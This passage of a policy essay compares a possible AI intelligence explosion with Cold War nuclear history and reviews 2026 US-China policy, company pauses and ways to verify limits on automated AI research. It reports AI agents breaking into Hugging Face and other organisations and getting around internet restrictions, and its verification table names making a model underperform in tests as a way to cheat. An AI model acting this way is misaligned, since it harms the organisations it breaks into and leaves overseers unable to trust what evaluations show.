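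The Americans expected their advantage to shrink, but using it in a preventive war would therefore have meant a third world war, with a good chance of losing Western Europe at the start. A state that expected its AI lead to bring a quick and nearly bloodless victory would not have this reason for restraint. But military planners in 1949 had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities and still doubted that the bomb could win a war by itself. A government whose best weapon was an AI system that had never been used in war should have even more doubt.

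The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence that the risk was low. Peace was 95 per cent likely if the chance of an American preventive war was 5 per cent, and still 70 per cent likely if that chance was 30 per cent. Observing peace once therefore raises the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 1.4. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments make a related mistake in behaving as if the absence of nuclear war so far means deterrence will work forever.

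### What the monopoly bought in negotiations

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. American officials hoped that their nuclear monopoly alone would make Stalin more willing to compromise, but Holloway recounts that the Soviet side took a hard line over the postwar settlement as early as the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Stalin feared that concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

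The strongest hint of an atomic threat came in July 1948, when Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. The Air Force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic bombs. Holloway thinks the American atomic monopoly made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. Its clearest benefit was that it made the Americans more confident, which helped them commit to defending Western Europe through NATO in 1949.

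The display of American power also led the Soviet Union to speed up its own atomic project, which had been small until August 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme. An AI demonstration could have a similar effect on a government that doesn't yet expect superintelligence, and most reports suggest that China's doesn't. If the United States used a lead in AI to disable another country's networks, for example, Chinese leaders might decide that they had to match American AI whatever it took.

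The US nuclear monopoly might have yielded more if Truman had pressed harder, so the case doesn't show that a large lead is useless for coercion. But explicit threats didn't clearly work in the following decade either. Eisenhower believed that hints of nuclear attack had ended the Korean War, but Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death was the decisive event. Nikita Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missiles during the Suez crisis of 1956 and thought he had forced them to withdraw, although most historians give far more credit to American financial pressure. Both men went on to rely on nuclear threats. Leaders who use an AI lead to make threats could also wrongly conclude that the threats worked.

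### A missile gap that did not exist

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range missiles. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had shown that a Soviet rocket could carry a warhead across the world. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. The Air Force had already made a similar mistake in 1955, when it predicted a "bomber gap".

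Eisenhower was sceptical because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a rapidly growing missile force. But the coverage was incomplete, and John F. Kennedy accused him of complacency. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had made it clear that the gap was in America's favour. Holloway gives these figures for the following year:

| Weapons in 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
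|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 203 | 36 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 144 | 72 |
| All nuclear weapons | over 27,000 | about 3,300 |

The United States took almost four years to disprove the missile gap, even though it only had to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Missiles need launch sites that a camera can photograph, but automated researchers don't, and an intelligence explosion might be over in less than four years.

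Secrecy and boasting helped cause these fears, and Holloway notes that bureaucratic interests reinforced them. A military service that wants more missiles has a reason to believe that the enemy has them. Rendall and colleagues see a parallel in the American story of an AI race with China. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and would profit from a competitive policy. Their warnings may still be true, but governments should check them against other evidence.

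A real gap can be dangerous as well. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons when Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but Holloway infers from the weapons he sent that he cared more about strengthening the Soviet Union's strategic position. The state that was behind gambled on closing the gap quickly with weapons it already had, rather than attacking. A country losing an AI race might take a similar gamble, such as deploying an unsafe system early or stationing missiles closer to its rival.

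In the 1950s each superpower also had a strong incentive to strike first if it expected an attack, because it could have destroyed many of the other's weapons on the ground, but neither did. Accurate warning would have been hard to get, acting on a false alarm would have started an unnecessary war, and neither side believed it could escape retaliation. Holloway adds that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers all knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and each knew that the others knew it. No comparable shared understanding exists about superintelligence. American and Chinese leaders may disagree about whether it is possible, and neither can be sure what the other believes.

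### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The two superpowers are a small sample, so a larger set of cases would be useful. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 to find the conditions under which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that governments only considered is valuable because a list of completed attacks would leave out every case in which leaders were tempted but held back.

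Three conditions made a country more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another's nuclear programme: the two countries had fought each other before, their foreign-policy interests diverged, and the country with the programme was highly autocratic. All three are measures of how threatening the rival looked. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge on Taiwan and much else. On these measures, the United States looks more likely to consider attacking Chinese AI than China does to consider attacking American AI, since only China is highly autocratic. This happens to agree with Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that the leading state may be the more dangerous one.

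The pattern does not carry over directly to AI, because the targets in the study could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas both leading AI powers can. Several of the attacks also took place during wars already under way, when bombing one more site added little risk. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s.

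One attack that never took place is closer to the AI case. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and approached the Soviet Union about joint action. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American leaders came to accept a nuclear-armed China, though they had greatly feared the prospect.

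The Israeli raid on Osirak shows why it is difficult to judge whether an attack succeeded. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed this French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, and had no bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme ten years later. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined uranium enrichment programme, which was a faster route to a bomb. We don't know what Saddam would have done without the raid, so it could have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or brought one closer.

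Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, altered the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them, and its total production of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's program vary widely, and some analysts doubt that it caused much delay. It did not lead to war, which was an advantage if the alternative was an air raid.

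Stuxnet supports MAIM's claim that a state can secretly damage a well-guarded project without provoking war, but it couldn't warn Iran's engineers while the failures looked like ordinary breakdowns. The bombing of Osirak was an unmistakable warning, and Iraq apparently responded by hiding its nuclear work better. A government that bombed data centres would have to expect the targeted state to hide its remaining AI work better too.

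### How AI differs from the bomb

Governments built the first atomic bombs, and Truman could decide whether to use them. AI development, however, is led by private companies. Chan and colleagues report that these companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. A rival state might blame the American government for a company's bid for dominance that the government hadn't noticed. A president who wanted to promise restraint would first have to gain control over the companies.

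The chips that run automated researchers can also serve hospitals and banks, so an attack on them would do far more civilian damage than Israel's strike on Osirak and would be harder to present as self-defence. AI's commercial value makes restraint harder for the developer too. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but the models that help with AI research are often the ones that customers most want to buy.

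Rivals may have less time to adjust to an AI breakthrough than American leaders had to adjust to the Soviet atomic bomb, because a company can immediately copy a trained AI system onto chips at several sites. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, but it barely altered the military balance. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November, and for a third at the end of December. American leaders had time to adjust because factories produced the material for bombs slowly.

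The greatest difference may be how much time governments have. Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme five months after the Soviet test. The policy paper he ordered arrived in April 1950, more than seven months after the test. It called for rapid rearmament, which seemed unrealistic until the Korean War began in June. In the 17-month example, if a government became convinced when the pace of progress had doubled and then worked at the same speed as Truman's, it would receive its policy paper at about the time progress became ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare their responses in advance. That would save time, but a ready-made plan for sabotage also makes a hasty attack easier.

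### What players do in war games

No historical case involves a technology that improves this quickly, so several groups have used tabletop exercises to simulate such a case. Players take the roles of governments or companies, receive news of events and decide how to respond, and the organisers work out the consequences.

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 war games when it wrote its *AI 2027* scenario. Players represent governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. The same people created the game and the scenario, and they assume that AI research accelerates sharply. Players' choices in a dangerous race may be informative, but the speed of the race follows from that assumption. The games also don't independently confirm the scenario, because they helped to shape it.

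*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In the game, teams acting for states and companies choose which technologies to develop and how to deal with one another. Races were destabilising, cybersecurity repeatedly mattered, and unexpected crises changed the course of play. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The game's designers also wrote the analysis, and facilitators' impressions are better evidence of common patterns than of how often each occurred.

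In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants play senior American officials who have to advise the president after an AI-related shock. A March 2026 report covers a scenario called "cyber surprise". This format can reveal which facts officials would ask for first and which powers they would find they lacked. It is less suited to predicting escalation, because the organisers have to imagine how the Chinese government would act.

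If the rules of a war game give control of the world to the first team to reach superintelligence, players will probably race, sabotage one another or both, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. Running the game another 43 times would show more precisely how people play under that rule, but it wouldn't provide evidence about whether the first state to reach superintelligence would actually gain that control.

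Organisers could learn more by varying the premise. They might tell half of the groups, chosen at random, that the rival's lead will become decisive in six months, and the other half that it will take ten years. If sabotage were much more common in the six-month groups, that would support the theoretical claim that fast shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones. They could vary the quality of intelligence about the rival in the same way, to see whether players who can observe its laboratories attack less often or just sooner.

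Players also don't face the consequences of their decisions. Holloway notes that in the early Cold War, military planners treated the bomb as another weapon, while the political leaders who would have had to order its use saw it as fundamentally different. Players are in some ways closer to the planners, and may be quicker to attack than a real president. Or they may be too cautious, if they know that colleagues are watching.

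A war game with only human decision-makers may misrepresent a crisis in which governments rely on AI for advice. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

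## What governments and companies have done so far

A government that expected AI to give its rival a decisive advantage within a few years would have strong reasons to act. It might stop selling chips to the rival, take control of its own AI laboratories or prepare to sabotage the rival's. War games can only suggest such responses, but the American and Chinese governments have made real decisions, which are evidence of what their leaders expect.

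### American talk and American policy

American officials often talk about AI as if the winner of the race will take everything. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), describes export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening as the plan's main tools against foreign adversaries. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He repeated it in November 2026, the day after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). By then he was calling the technology SI, for "super intelligence".

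American policy has been milder. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the government still licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to China. On 16 November the government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Trump said that week that he wanted China to get only older chips. He said he would also accept selling none, but that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These policies show that the government wants to stay ahead, but it would presumably sell China no chips if it believed that a few more might let China dominate the United States within two years.

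The US government has been cautious in its approach to its own AI companies. Trump abolished his predecessor's safety review of AI models early in 2025, then signed an order for a new one in June 2026. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review the most powerful models, but the final version gave it 30 days after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

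In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. But according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, which makes it sound less like preparation for a confrontation.

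Government budgets reveal little about what American officials expect, because private companies pay for most AI development.

### What China seems to want

Chinese official documents put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

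China's chip purchases may be better evidence of what it expects from AI than its documents are. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. A government that expected an intelligence explosion by 2028 would probably want every chip it could get. Building a domestic industry makes more sense for a competition that lasts decades. The inference is weak, though, since Bessent had reason to play down the sales, and China might avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

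Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, argues that American actors largely constructed the story of a race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper he co-wrote that examines technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would profit from such policies.

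Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is most convincing about superintelligence specifically. China clearly competes in AI, and its best models are only months behind American ones, but nothing in its public conduct shows a crash programme to automate AI research before the United States does. A secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme, so the argument can't rule one out. It does put the burden of proof on people who say that China is racing and that the United States therefore has to race too.

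Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI programme, and there is no public evidence that either has done so. The hostile acts reported so far are more familiar. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, American officials are investigating suspected chip smuggling, and Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. These acts fit espionage, the first rung of the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but states were already spying on each other's industries long before superintelligence became a concern.

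### Calls to slow down, and some pauses

The strongest signs of alarm in 2026 came from the companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. According to a *New York Times* headline cited by Rendall and colleagues, Trump answered that a smart president is all that's needed.

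Some companies had already paused part of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all tool use by them, until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

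These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it could stop for long. With Chinese models about seven months behind, OpenAI could pause for two weeks and barely affect the American lead. But the next American company is rarely more than three months behind, so most of the pressure to resume comes from inside the United States. An agreement among American companies could relieve much of that pressure even if China didn't take part.

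### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that he called morally binding. The companies promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 3 December officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

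| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

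These dates are early for a government programme, and the controls address the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors will need common standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies stressed this need and plan to coordinate through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. None of the milestones limits how much AI research a company may automate or requires it to report how fast its models are improving.

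### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments then announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue and promised one "in" November.

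The channel could be useful in an accident. If agents from a Chinese company broke into an American power utility on their own, a prompt warning might keep Washington from treating the intrusion as an attack by the Chinese state. The channel would help much less with an intelligence explosion, unless both governments agreed that a sudden acceleration in AI research counts as an "incident", a term neither text defines.

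Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States and China would advance their AI dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted him as saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods.

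The main result, which Bessent described on television the next day, was an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and didn't mention military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details.

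At the same summit, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The two leading powers have not yet issued a written statement on AI that is as definite.

Even a detailed version of the military understanding would not solve the commitment problem. A person could approve every strike, and one side could still win the war because its AI had found every flaw in the other's networks. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in the Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the talks may prevent accidents, but they won't reassure a government that fears that advantage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

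### Three priorities, and the case for pressing ahead

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for one.

Governments could learn more by having independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or by stationing auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators already do with resident inspectors at power plants. They could limit an explosion by making further development depend on adequate safety measures, capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or arranging with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads in an emergency. Chan and colleagues want countries to share information about incidents, negotiate agreements, and decide whether and how they would deter others from rapidly scaling up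 automated research. They refer readers to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a proposal by the AI Futures Project, for more on agreements and deterrence.

Preparation includes emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control, and faster ways for governments to make decisions. It also includes protecting checks on power, for example by giving legislatures and courts their own AI tools so that the executive isn't the only branch with access to very capable systems.

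Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favourite. They also see delay as a drawback, because an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

People who want to press ahead give that drawback much more weight, and they doubt that rivals would slow down too. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a serious argument if China would keep going during an American pause, because the United States would give up its advantage without making anyone safer. It is weaker if the greater danger comes from the leader's own systems. In the summer of 2026, American companies' agents broke into other organisations without anyone telling them to, and a larger lead would not have prevented that.

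The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants to go much further than Chan and colleagues. She has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that it can't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are. Wang helped write the strategy that proposed MAIM, so his alarm is not new, but he now works for a company competing to build such systems.

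A national ban would be simpler to enforce than an international limit because a government can inspect its own companies. But it would raise the same worry about rivals, and an agreement with China could address that worry only if each side could check what the other was doing.

### How to verify a limit on automated research

A large training run is hard to hide because it keeps many chips working together for months. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has and roughly how it uses them can calculate the largest run it could have done. Automated research, however, can look just like running models for customers, so inspectors would have to know what the work was for.

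They would also have to account for nearly all of the chips. If a company hid 1 per cent of its computing, a training run that normally takes 10 per cent of its chips for three months would take two and a half years on the hidden chips. But Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers once AI matches top experts, and 1 per cent of that is 200,000, or 20,000 at the bottom of their range. A check good enough to catch secret training could therefore miss a secret research workforce larger than the official one.

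If experiments are the bottleneck, the hidden researchers might achieve little, and inspectors would do better to enforce a limit on the compute used for experiments. That limit would fail too if AI systems can learn a lot from very small experiments. The dispute about whether research labour can substitute for chips therefore affects arms control as well as forecasting.

| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors would need to know | How a company might cheat |
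|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | How many chips work together, and for how long | Split a run among several sites |
| Number of AI systems doing research | What each running copy is working on | Present research as work for customers |
| Computing for experiments | The purpose of many small jobs | Present experiments as customers' own training |
| Rise in capability per year | Scores of the best internal model | Withhold that model or make it underperform in tests |

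*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Cheating would require defeating several layers at once. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

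Whistleblowers may be the most important way to detect violations of a limit on automated research, because employees know whether a computing job is research, which power use doesn't reveal. But as AI takes over the work, fewer employees will know what it is doing, so whistleblowers will become less useful just as an intelligence explosion begins.

Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. Anthropic redacted important findings from METR's report even though METR is not a competitor. A Chinese inspector who could tell how an American laboratory was using its AI systems would probably also learn something about its algorithms. Inspectors therefore need a way to check something narrow, such as whether research used more than an agreed share of computing, without learning what the research was. Governments could begin by inspecting their own companies, because they can compel them to disclose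 information and mistakes are less dangerous.

### Gaps in the reporting laws

Current laws give governments little of the information they would need. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. Their examples include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but a company can comply without saying what share of its research AI does or how quickly its algorithms are improving.

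Many rules also take effect when a company releases a model. The June order, for example, is meant to let the American government see powerful models before the public does. A company could use its best model for research for months before planning any release, or never release it. A 30-day review would also be slow in the 17-month example. Near the end of that period, training efficiency would nearly quadruple during the review, and the company could already be using the gains internally.

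Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors the figures on automation, pace and research spending that outsiders now lack. Companies would also have to report how they decide whether to expand internal use of their research systems, and any incidents involving those systems. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some threshold.

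The timing of reports would matter as much as their content. California's default is one summary every three months, which suits a field that changes from year to year. Late in the 17-month example, however, a government that relied on quarterly reports could see rapid but manageable progress in one report and learn from the next that the explosion had already happened.
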